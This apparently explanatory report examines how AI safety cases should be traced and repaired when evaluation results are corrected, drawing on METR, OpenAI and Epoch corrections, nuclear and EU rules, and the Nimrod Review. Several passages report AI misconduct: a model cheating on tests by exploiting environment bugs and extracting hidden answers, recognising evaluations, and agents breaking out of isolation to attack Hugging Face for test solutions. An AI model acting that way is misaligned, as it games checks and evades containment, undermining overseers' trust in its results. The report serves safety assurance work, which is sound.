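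Ikhwantri and Marijan then tested whether programs could predict if two elements of a human-written argument were linked. They gave each program equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs and measured how often it ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one. Guessing would score 50%. Three small language models given only the text scored between 51% and 59%. The best program trained on human-written arguments scored about 86%, but it also used the pattern of other links in the argument, and without those links its score fell to 68%. The lower figure is the better guide for a prose report, where the program would start with no links. The language models dated from 2024 and had at most 8 billion parameters, so newer and larger ones may do much better.

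A test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs is also easier than the task in practice. Suppose a program recognises 80% of real links and wrongly accepts 20% of unlinked pairs. Its precision on a balanced test is 80%. But an argument with 24 elements might have 23 links among 552 possible parent-child pairs. The program would find about 18 of the real links and report about 106 false ones, for a precision of roughly 15%. Precision would be even lower in a longer report.

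Before relying on a language model, a developer could test it on the developer's own documents, using past changes whose effects engineers have already worked out by hand. The developer would give the model the report as it stood before each change and count the affected passages the model misses. The test should include passages like sentences 5 and 6, which depend on a result without citing it. Recall matters more than precision because a person will check whatever the model flags but may never look at what it leaves out.

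*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes using automation for low-impact claims and keeping manual work for high-stakes ones. This is a reasonable way to divide the checking once someone has found the affected claims. It is less suitable for finding them, because a passage may look unimportant until someone traces what depends on it. For example, a sentence about how the developer wrote 400 test requests would probably count as low-impact, even though the case for the safeguards depends on it.

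## When AI evaluation results change

Much of the evidence in AI safety cases comes from evaluations, and an evaluation result can change long after the test even if the model has not. The scoring bug in E1 is invented, but real examples are common. In 2026, METR (a non-profit that tests what AI models can do), Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI progress) and OpenAI each corrected or withdrew results that people had been using to judge frontier models.

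The cause of a change is a good guide to where an engineer should look next.

| What turned out to be wrong | Usual effect on the result | Claims it usually affects | Other results that share the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring or curve fitting | Too high or too low | Claims that cite a level or a trend | Everything processed by the same version of the program |
| Test items | Strict tests understate ability, lenient ones overstate it | Claims that a model stays below a threshold | Every model tested on those items, and tests built from similar material |
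| Test material in the training data | Too high | Claims that a score predicts performance on new tasks | Other models trained on the same public data |
| Weak elicitation | Ability too low | Claims that a model cannot do something | Every test run with the same setup |
| Cheating, or recognising the test | Cheating inflates scores, recognition can distort behaviour | Claims about conduct outside the test | Tests the model can exploit or recognise in the same way |
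| Isolation of the test environment | Hard to predict | Claims that testing is safe and that attempts are independent | Everything run in the same environment, including training |

G1 is a claim that M cannot do something often, so an evaluation error that understates M's ability is dangerous, while one that overstates it leaves G1 with more margin than its author thought. For safeguards, the dangerous error is one that overstates how well they work. If the developer had trained the filter on the 400 requests in E2, for example, the filter might block those and let others through, and G2 would look better supported than it is.

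### METR's fitting error

METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It gives models about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a post of 20 March, METR (2026) gives the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The program should have chosen the h and β that best explained the results. Until 3 March 2026, it also subtracted a penalty that grew with β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

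Not every figure moved the same way. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 but only 45 minutes when β is 0.5. The penalty had pushed β down, which generally made the 80% horizons too short. The fix therefore added margin to a claim that a recent model's 50% horizon is below some limit, but reduced the margin for the same claim about its 80% horizon, so an engineer has to know which horizon a claim cites.

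METR fits each model separately, so a mistake in one model's test results would not affect the others, but a mistake in the fitting program affects every model and the trend. The penalty lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, so it probably made progress look slightly faster than it was.

A manifest would have to be quite detailed to show this change. METR left the penalty in the program but made it negligible by raising a setting from 10 to 100,000, so a manifest that gave only the name of the fitting method would look the same before and after.

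METR then tried other reasonable analyses, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model with the longest horizon at the time. In one, it changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the horizon. So a developer who repairs a broken easy test, and turns a false failure into a success, can lower the model's measured ability. Rerunning the calculation is safer than guessing whether a correction will raise or lower the result.

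The choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of this, often a factor of two in either direction. A claim that allowed for the whole range would usually still have held after the March fix, but one that relied on a single figure might not have.

The estimated lengths of long tasks are another shared input that could later be corrected. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 in January, it had measured how long people take on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and the March post suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. If someone timed people on the long tasks and found the estimates too high, the horizons of all the strongest models would fall.

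### Faulty problems in coding and mathematics tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model passes a problem if its code passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set. A correct solution to one of these 82 problems could fail the tests. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that it did not describe.

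Because OpenAI chose problems that the model often failed, the audit could find tests that were too strict but was likely to miss tests that were too lenient. For a safety case, it is right to check failures first, since a false failure makes a model seem less capable than it is. The bug in E1 caused false failures. M's developer could not have found it by rechecking only successes, because no attempts were marked as successes.

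OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

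This time the errors could clearly make scores too low or too high. Many tests were too strict, but others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The best models had scored 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points of that, so at least 10 points came from tasks that OpenAI now considers broken. The tests on those tasks may have been lenient, or the models may have guessed or remembered requirements that the problem left out. Nobody could say without rescoring whether a particular model's score would go up or down.

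A developer who had repaired a safety case in February by replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro would have had to repair it again. Both benchmarks turn past code changes into problems and reuse the tests that came with those changes. Programmers wrote each test to check one particular change, not every correct way of making it. An engineer should check whether substitute evidence has the same weakness as the withdrawn evidence before accepting it.

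On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that a review of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected set on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, so the errors affected 42% of the original 350. Scores rose, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts. A claim that one model is no better at mathematics than another would probably still hold after the correction, but a claim that a model solves fewer than some fixed share of the problems might not.

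For the month between the two announcements, anyone who relied on an old score knew it was probably wrong but had no replacement. A safety case needs a way to show this state, such as the "awaiting review" mark suggested earlier for E3.

### Test material seen in training

The SWE-bench Verified audit also found that models had been trained on some of the problems or their published solutions. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible because their tests required things that the problem statements did not mention. OpenAI then had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each could reproduce details of some problems or solutions that it could only have learned in training.

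This fault spreads through the training data, which an evaluation's manifest does not list. E1's manifest names the checkpoint M-0412 but not its training data. To find every result that a leaked test affects, an engineer would also need a manifest for the checkpoint. The developer's access to the test matters too. Epoch discloses that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has exclusive access to part of it, so a reader of an OpenAI model's score should ask which part of the benchmark the score covers.

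An inflated capability score can weaken a safety case because developers also use such scores to check their test setups. Suppose the developer of M had supported A1, the assumption that the setup draws out M's full ability, by showing that M matched the best published coding scores in the same harness. If M had memorised the answers, the match would not be evidence about the harness. A1 would then lose its support, and so would both legs of the argument for G1.

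METR's March post shows how to investigate such a suspicion. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorised answers, and the model also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR concluded that a few tasks can have a large influence on the estimate. This explanation is plausible, but it relies partly on Anthropic's own statement, and a safety case that uses the longer figure should record that reliance.

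### Setups that draw out more

A result can also change because someone finds a better way to run the test. Epoch's FrontierMath settings allow a model 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), make it submit an answer soon after 660,000, and stop each calculation it runs after 30 seconds. These limits are sensible, but a score obtained under them depends on both the model and the limits. If looser limits produced a higher score, the old score would still be accurate for the original settings, but it would no longer support a claim about what the model can do.

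Ordinary use can reveal as much as a new test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and later restored limited access. The earlier results may all have been correct, but they did not cover long tasks. The evidence for any other model that OpenAI had cleared with the same tests would have the same gap.

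For M, a stronger setup would challenge A1. The context rule would then lead to E1 and E3 even if nobody had found a mistake in either.

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three estimates. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

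| How METR treats attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rows show the same recorded attempts scored under different rules. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. The result could change again under a different setup, because METR believes prompts and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats.

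METR had to use another argument to reach a conclusion about risk. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

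This is a reasonable use of a second leg, but a reader cannot trace it far. METR does not name the benchmarks, and OpenAI had withdrawn its support for one prominent coding benchmark four months earlier. If the trend includes METR's own time horizons, it also depends on the fitting program and the estimated task lengths.

Cheating is evidence about a model's conduct as well as its ability. METR found the overt cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would therefore probably notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to evade detection. An unexpectedly good result can therefore undercut the same claim as a bad one, and a program that raises an alarm only when results get worse would miss it.

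METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently outside tests, so the results of every behavioural test with the same revealing features would be in doubt. This is another reason A1 could be false in the example case.

### Tests that were not isolated

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the sharing site Hugging Face during an internal test of cyberattack skills called ExploitGym. The models were looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI had described such tests as running in a "highly isolated environment", and this one gave the models no direct internet access. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents (separate running copies of the models) from one another. A joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI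 safety, found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

A premise changed, though nobody had reported a wrong test score. In a diagram of the argument, the premise would appear as an assumption attached near the top, so doubt about it extends to everything beneath it.

The incident most obviously contradicts any claim that running the test endangers nobody outside the company. The scores are also in doubt, because a model that obtains the solutions has not shown that it can solve the problems. Less obviously, the confidence bounds calculated earlier for E1 require independent attempts, which agents in contact with one another do not make. The incident also provided new evidence, since OpenAI acknowledged that it implied the capabilities seen in tests apply to real systems. A developer could therefore no longer discount high scores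 by arguing that the tests were artificial.

The next task is to work out how long the premise had been false. OpenAI's technical report dates the first contact between agents to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about such activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After such an alert, an engineer maintaining a safety case would also ask which results assumed that the agents could not communicate, and would need the run date of every test since at least May to answer.

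The premise also applied to far more than one test of one model. The ExploitGym experiments involved tens of thousands of agents across several models, and OpenAI used the same kind of isolated virtual computer for its evaluations and for some of its training data.

OpenAI's response resembled a cautious impact analysis, in effect treating everything that shared the premise as potentially affected. It paused all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from scored attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI was responding both to the incident and to early evidence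 that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. In August, it said that a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments.

By November OpenAI had changed how it used this premise. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and treats it as one of several layers of protection. OpenAI now also has its strongest models try to break out of the research environment. These attempts turn the assumption into a claim supported by evidence, and that evidence can go out of date.

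### Reports that rely on an earlier model's report

Developers release new models every few months, and the quickest way to argue that a new model is safe is to compare it with the previous one. The new model's report then depends on the previous model's report.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, for example, built on its earlier report on GPT-5. That report had found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or uncontrolled self-replication. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk step of this kind because it involved no changes in design, training incentives or access that mattered for risk, and its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was in line with the trend.

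The conclusion therefore depends on at least the finding about GPT-5, the absence of important changes, and the time horizon. An error in the GPT-5 report would carry over into the later report even if every test of the newer model were perfect.

The March fix tests the last of the three. METR's summary still gave 2 hours 42 minutes after the fix. Even the largest reduction METR reported, 20%, would lower this only to about 2 hours 10 minutes, well inside the report's range of 75 to 350 minutes. A shorter horizon also makes the model look less dangerous. The conclusion therefore stands, but with a dated note saying so, readers would not have had to work this out themselves.

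Correcting an evaluation result can strengthen a comparison while weakening the argument that uses it, and tracing alone does not reveal this. Suppose M's developer releases a successor, M2, and argues that M2 is only slightly better than M at the test attack and that M was safe to release. M2 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, marked by a sound scorer, against 0 of 10 for M. The developer then corrects E1, and M's result also becomes 2 in 10. M2 now looks no better than M at the attack, which strengthens the first claim. But the argument also needs M to have been safe to release, and that claim has lost much of its support. Someone who read only the M2 report might think the correction had strengthened the whole argument.

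If the developer had marked M2's attempts with attack scorer 1.0, M2's own result would be suspect too. And if a report on a third model compared that model only with M2, a search of the report for E1 would find nothing.

The closure of a manifest solves this if the developer treats each report as an item with its own version and manifest. The report on the third model would list the M2 report, which would list the M report, which would list E1. As with repeated runs of E2, the developer should compare each new model with a fixed standard as well as with the previous model.

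Some of these dependencies span companies. When METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not a large advance over the best existing models, it relied on measurements of those models, some of which were presumably built by OpenAI's competitors. Correcting a competitor's score could therefore make an OpenAI model look more or less alarming.

### What published reports record

METR, OpenAI and Epoch all publicly explained their corrections, but none listed the safety reports that had cited the old figures. No known safety report from a developer can be tied to a specific corrected result, so it is unclear whether any developer revised one because of these corrections. The closest examples are the two METR reports traced above, but METR is an outside evaluator.

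OpenAI comes closest to acknowledging the dependence. It writes that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, and that coding results inform its decisions under the Preparedness Framework. It does not say which decisions drew on SWE-bench Verified or SWE-Bench Pro, so outsiders cannot check them.

Records of which versions produced an evaluation result are better than records of which claims rely on it. Epoch keeps a dated list of changes to FrontierMath and still makes the first version available. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results from its two task sets separately and links to the code and raw data, so a developer who cited an old horizon could recalculate it. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI supplied, including the final checkpoint, another version of the model, access to its unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up the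 harness. An engineer can use any of these records to find out what a result was made from, but finding the claims that use the result is much harder.

Confidentiality is part of the reason. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, and METR warns that the company could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first studies it describes as complementing its safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may have to redact the evidence behind a conclusion but can explain how the redaction affects that conclusion. A redacted report could still give each hidden item a label and a version, so that readers would know something had changed without learning what it was.

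Apollo will also name the claims it assesses, which makes them much easier to link to evidence. Two of its four claims are that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The first depends on the second, because finding no attempts is little evidence if the monitors could not have detected them. A fault in the monitoring would therefore affect both claims, even though they are listed separately.

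A few developers have begun to state the conditions their conclusions depend on. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A lapse in any of those safeguards therefore challenges the conclusion, and an engineer knows where to start reassessing it.

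OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also ask developers to store transcripts of training runs, evaluations and internal use so that nobody can alter them. The stated purpose is to help investigate incidents, but developers could also rescore the transcripts.

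## Repairing the case and deciding what may continue

Once an engineer knows which claims a change has damaged, somebody has to repair the argument and decide what the system may do until the repair is finished. The recovery phase in Kelly and McDermid's method ends when the argument is again correct, consistent and complete.

### Three ways to repair an argument

Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the engineer can weaken a requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence.

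Weakening a requirement takes the least work of any repair and is the easiest to abuse. The corrected E1 has an upper bound of about 51%, so it would support a version of G1 with the threshold raised from 30% to 55%. But the developer chose 30% because the argument for G0 depended on it, so anyone who raised it would have to argue that release is safe even if M completes the attack half the time.

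Restricting the context keeps the claim but applies it to fewer situations. An airline could fly an aircraft within narrower limits, and M's developer could sell to fewer customers.

More evidence can restore a claim unchanged if the claim is true. If it is false, the engineers have to change the system. In one of Kelly and McDermid's examples, engineers can no longer support the claim that no single failure leads to a hazard, so they add a redundant component. They may also have to weigh cost and availability when choosing a repair.

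Kelly and McDermid repair the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards, although damage spreads upwards from the evidence. In their example, a system's failure probability must stay below 1 in 1,000 a year. A fault tree puts it at 0.13 in 1,000, but operating experience later contradicts the component failure rates used. An engineer who started at the bottom might simply order better components. By starting at the top, the engineer sees that the estimate could rise nearly eightfold before reaching the limit, and can work out how good the new components have to be.

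A repair is also a change, so the engineer has to trace its effects as they traced the original damage. A new component may invalidate a test elsewhere in the case, and reaching a consistent argument can take several rounds.

### Finishing the reactor example

In Kelly and McDermid's reactor example, a flaw in the timing-analysis tool damaged the claim that the trip system takes at most 2.7 seconds to respond. The engineers could accept the damage and rely on the timing tests, or postpone the repair and handle it with other changes. They could also discard the static analysis and build a different argument for the 5-second limit. Kelly and McDermid prefer to repeat the analysis with a corrected tool, because only the tool was at fault.

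The engineers then check this repair for side effects. It damages nothing else, but they must keep the existing assumption about instruction timings when they repeat the analysis.

Suppose the new worst case is 2.9 seconds. Working downwards, the engineer first confirms that the 5-second claim still holds, though the margin has shrunk from 2.3 seconds to 2.1, then changes "2.7" to "2.9" in the claim below it. The next claim is only that engineers used static analysis to find the slowest path, so its wording can stay. Finally, the engineer must update the evidence reference at the bottom to point to the new results.

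If the new figure were 5.2 seconds, the engineer would stop at the first step and ask for a faster design, and rewording the lower claims would waste time. The repaired argument still has no claim that the tool works. The engineers could add one and support it with runs of the corrected tool on programs whose timing they already know.

Kelly and McDermid recommend writing a justification on the diagram wherever an engineer decides that a change has no impact. If the decision is wrong, the search for further impact ends too early, and without a written reason a later reader cannot tell the decision from an oversight.

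### An impact record for the corrected test

The record below applies this advice to the scoring bug. Its dates and findings are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Attack scorer 1.0 marked two successful attacks as failures. E1 version 2 replaces 0 in 10 with 2 in 10 |
| Dates | Approval of G0: 30 April 2026. Discovery of the bug: 9 June 2026 |
| Decision that used the old result | Release of M to all customers |
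| Search for the same fault | Attack scorer 1.0 appears in E1's manifest and, through the source of the prompts, in the closure of E2's |
| E1 | Affected. The 95% upper bound is now 51% |
| E2 | No impact. A different scorer counted the refusals. The authors of the 400 requests worked through all ten transcripts, and 61 requests use methods from the two successful attacks |
| E3 | No impact on the data. The trial's records do not show how many professionals could already do the task |
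| A1 | No impact. The developer tried only one test setup, so wrong scores did not influence the choice |
| G1 | Failed. The evidence does not support "under 30%" |
| G2 | No impact on the refusal rate. A reviewer must confirm that 98% is strict enough for a model that can complete the attack |
| G0 | Failed, because it needs G1 |
| Documents to correct | Safety report, release approval, and any later report that compares a model with M |

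The entry for E2 gives a reason that others can check by opening the request set, which is stronger than an assurance that the authors did not use the scores. The entry for G2 reopens a question that the diagram does not show.

The developer then compares three repairs.

| Repair | What it would take | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test with 100 attempts | A repaired scorer, checked against transcripts that people have marked, and about two weeks | New transcripts may show methods that E2's 400 requests leave out, so E2 needs another review |
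| Restrict M to vetted customers | A working block on everyone else, and a new claim that vetted customers will not misuse M | E2's requests may not resemble what these customers ask |
| Rely on E3 | Proof that the trial would have exposed a success rate of 30% | G1 would have a single, indirect leg |

A larger rerun is more likely to support a true claim. A test of 30 attempts allows at most 4 successes. If M's true rate is 20%, it has only a 26% chance of staying within that limit, so the developer would probably fail to support a true claim. With 100 attempts, the limit is 22 successes, and the chance of staying within it rises to 74%.

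The developer should choose the number of attempts in advance and report every run. A model with a true rate of exactly 30% has a 3% chance of passing a 30-attempt test. If the developer ran that test five times and kept the best result, the chance of a false pass would be 14%.

A sensible decision here is to restrict access immediately, carry out the 100-attempt rerun, and reject E3 as the only support for G1. The record would close with these entries:

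- **Until the rerun is complete:** vetted customers only, from 10 June. If the vetting or the block isn't ready by then, nobody has access.
- **If M succeeds 22 times or fewer:** reinstate G1, review E2 against the new transcripts, and then reconsider general release.
- **If M succeeds more than 22 times:** G1 stays failed, and the restriction continues until the developer has a different argument for G0.
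- **Who decides:** the executive responsible for release, advised by a reviewer who did not approve the original case.
- **Expiry:** 10 July. Access for vetted customers ends on that date unless the executive renews it in writing.

The expiry date keeps a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent just because everyone is too busy to revisit it. The developer can impose the restriction only because customers reach M through its interface. If it had published the model's weights, it could not have taken them back.

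### Changes that need a nuclear regulator's approval

Kelly and McDermid do not say whether the reactor may run while the engineers repeat the timing analysis. Regulators in several industries have rules on when a change needs approval or a safety case needs revision, but the triggers differ.

American nuclear operators follow a regulation called 10 CFR 50.59, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. An operator may change a plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. Four of these apply when a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in:

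- the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis already covers
- the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- the consequences of such an accident
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

The operator also needs approval if the change could create a new type of accident, cause important equipment to malfunction with a new result, or exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material. The eighth criterion covers departures from the evaluation method in the safety analysis. An earlier version of the rule depended on whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question", a term that NRC staff proposed to delete (NRC, 1999).

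The criterion about methods would be useful for AI evaluations. A nuclear operator may adjust an element of an approved method without outside approval if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Suppose M's developer adopted this rule and then wanted to switch to a scorer that found fewer successful attacks. The new scorer would make the safety case look stronger although M had not changed, so the developer would need outside approval before using it.

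When an operator decides a change does not need approval, it must write down the basis for that decision. It must also send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months and keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. These written evaluations are much like Kelly and McDermid's "no impact" notes, except that they are required by law.

The regulation covers changes that an operator proposes, but not what to do when someone finds a mistake in an old analysis of an unchanged plant, which is the situation M's developer faces.

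The NRC may soon relax 50.59. On 1 July it announced a package that included two proposed changes to the rule (NRC, 2026), which Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes. Operators could use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal. They could also change some methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking the methods and their uncertainty. The NRC's chairman hoped that the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The first major reactor rule from the wider reform covers the reuse of test data from government reactor projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

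The proposal would save operators time but remove some outside checks on the people who stand to gain from a favourable method. An AI developer that judges the results of its own tests has the same conflict of interest.

### Triggers in rules for autonomous vehicles and AI

UL 4600, whose latest edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is a standard for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. ULSE's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* explains that the safety case continues throughout the system's life. The scope published by GlobalSpec includes field data, software updates and changes in the vehicle's surroundings. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a company assesses its own compliance and also needs an independent assessment, but the independent assessor may be one of its employees. An employee can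 still be a good critic if somebody other than the project's manager decides their pay and promotion.

For general-purpose AI, the most detailed triggers are in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Developers who sign it write a Model Report that justifies why a model's risks are acceptable. The report must include the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Signatories must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". Examples of such grounds are:

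- one of the conditions listed in the report has occurred
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed, or will change
- people are using the model in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

The last of these covers the scoring bug. The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. For E1, five randomly chosen transcripts out of the ten would have had a 78% chance of including at least one of the two successful attacks, so an attentive outside reader might have found the bug before the developer did.

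If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, then five business days to give the EU's AI Office access to the confirmed update. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

The Code also requires a new report every six months on a developer's most capable models, but a developer can skip the report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. M qualifies for this exemption because the model has not changed. The regular review would therefore miss the scoring bug unless someone recognised that the bug undermined the justification.

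OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies the Code to the company's own models with some differences in wording (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the report every six months, except for models whose capabilities have not *materially* changed. The framework's examples of grounds for an update include further training, riskier uses and serious incidents. They do not include a faulty evaluation, but the list is only illustrative, so one could still count.

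The same framework contains a stronger principle for deciding what may continue. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. By that standard, M's developer should assume that M's success rate may be 30% or more until a new test shows otherwise.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used different triggers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), it required full testing of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms, or after six months of fine-tuning. A scoring bug would have met neither condition. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with one built around regular Risk Reports.

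| Rule | Who decides | Time limit | Does the scoring bug trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 | The operator, or the NRC if a criterion applies | Before the change | No, nobody proposed a change |
| EU Code | The developer, which then informs the AI Office | "Reasonable" time, then five business days | Yes, if it materially undermines the justification |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | No fixed number of days, plus a six-monthly check | Probably, under the general wording |
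| Anthropic's 2025 policy (replaced) | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | At the thresholds for compute and fine-tuning | No |

The EU Code also presumes that a developer has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. For M, this would mean the person responsible for sales could not close the impact record.

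The Code covers the decision to proceed in a separate measure from the duty to update a report, and an impact record should likewise have a separate entry for that decision. Updating the report does not determine whether the model stays on sale, because a developer could send the AI Office an accurate correction on time while every customer continued to use M.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All fourteen people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a hot pipe. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave examined why the aircraft's safety case had not prevented the accident.

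BAE Systems prepared the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved treated it as a formality because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, having flown for decades. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser accepted the work without proper scrutiny.

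The fault here was mainly bad original analysis. The hot pipes and the refuelling equipment were on the aircraft long before work on the safety case began, so the analysts could have found the danger. Failed maintenance is a different fault, in which a claim was reasonable when reviewers approved it, but nobody acted when later information undermined it. The Nimrod's history may include an example of this too. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which was a good reason to re-examine the fire hazards.

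To tell failed maintenance from bad original analysis, an investigator can ask what the people who wrote the safety case could have known on the day of approval. If maintenance failed, engineers can start from the new information and trace its effects. If the original analysis was bad, they need to return to the hazards themselves, because tracing is unreliable when the claims and links came from that analysis.

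The example case could fall into either category or both. If M's developer never checked attack scorer 1.0 against transcripts marked by people, the original analysis was poor. If a programmer found the bug in June and nobody reopened the safety case, maintenance failed.

### Does constant revision only produce paperwork?

Haddon-Cave's findings support the common objection that safety cases produce documents instead of safety. Feakins and colleagues call the problem "paper safety", meaning exercises that rubber-stamp a decision somebody has already made, and cite Tim Kelly's 2008 criticism of safety cases as "shelf-ware". Frequent revision could make the problem worse. Engineers who spend a week updating a report that nobody will use have a week less to test the model, and reviewers who receive a new version every month may stop reading.

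Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related criticism. As Feakins and colleagues describe it, he thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case is meant to support that work. The people writing it should gather evidence about risks throughout development and use what they learn to change the system, well before anyone has to defend a release.

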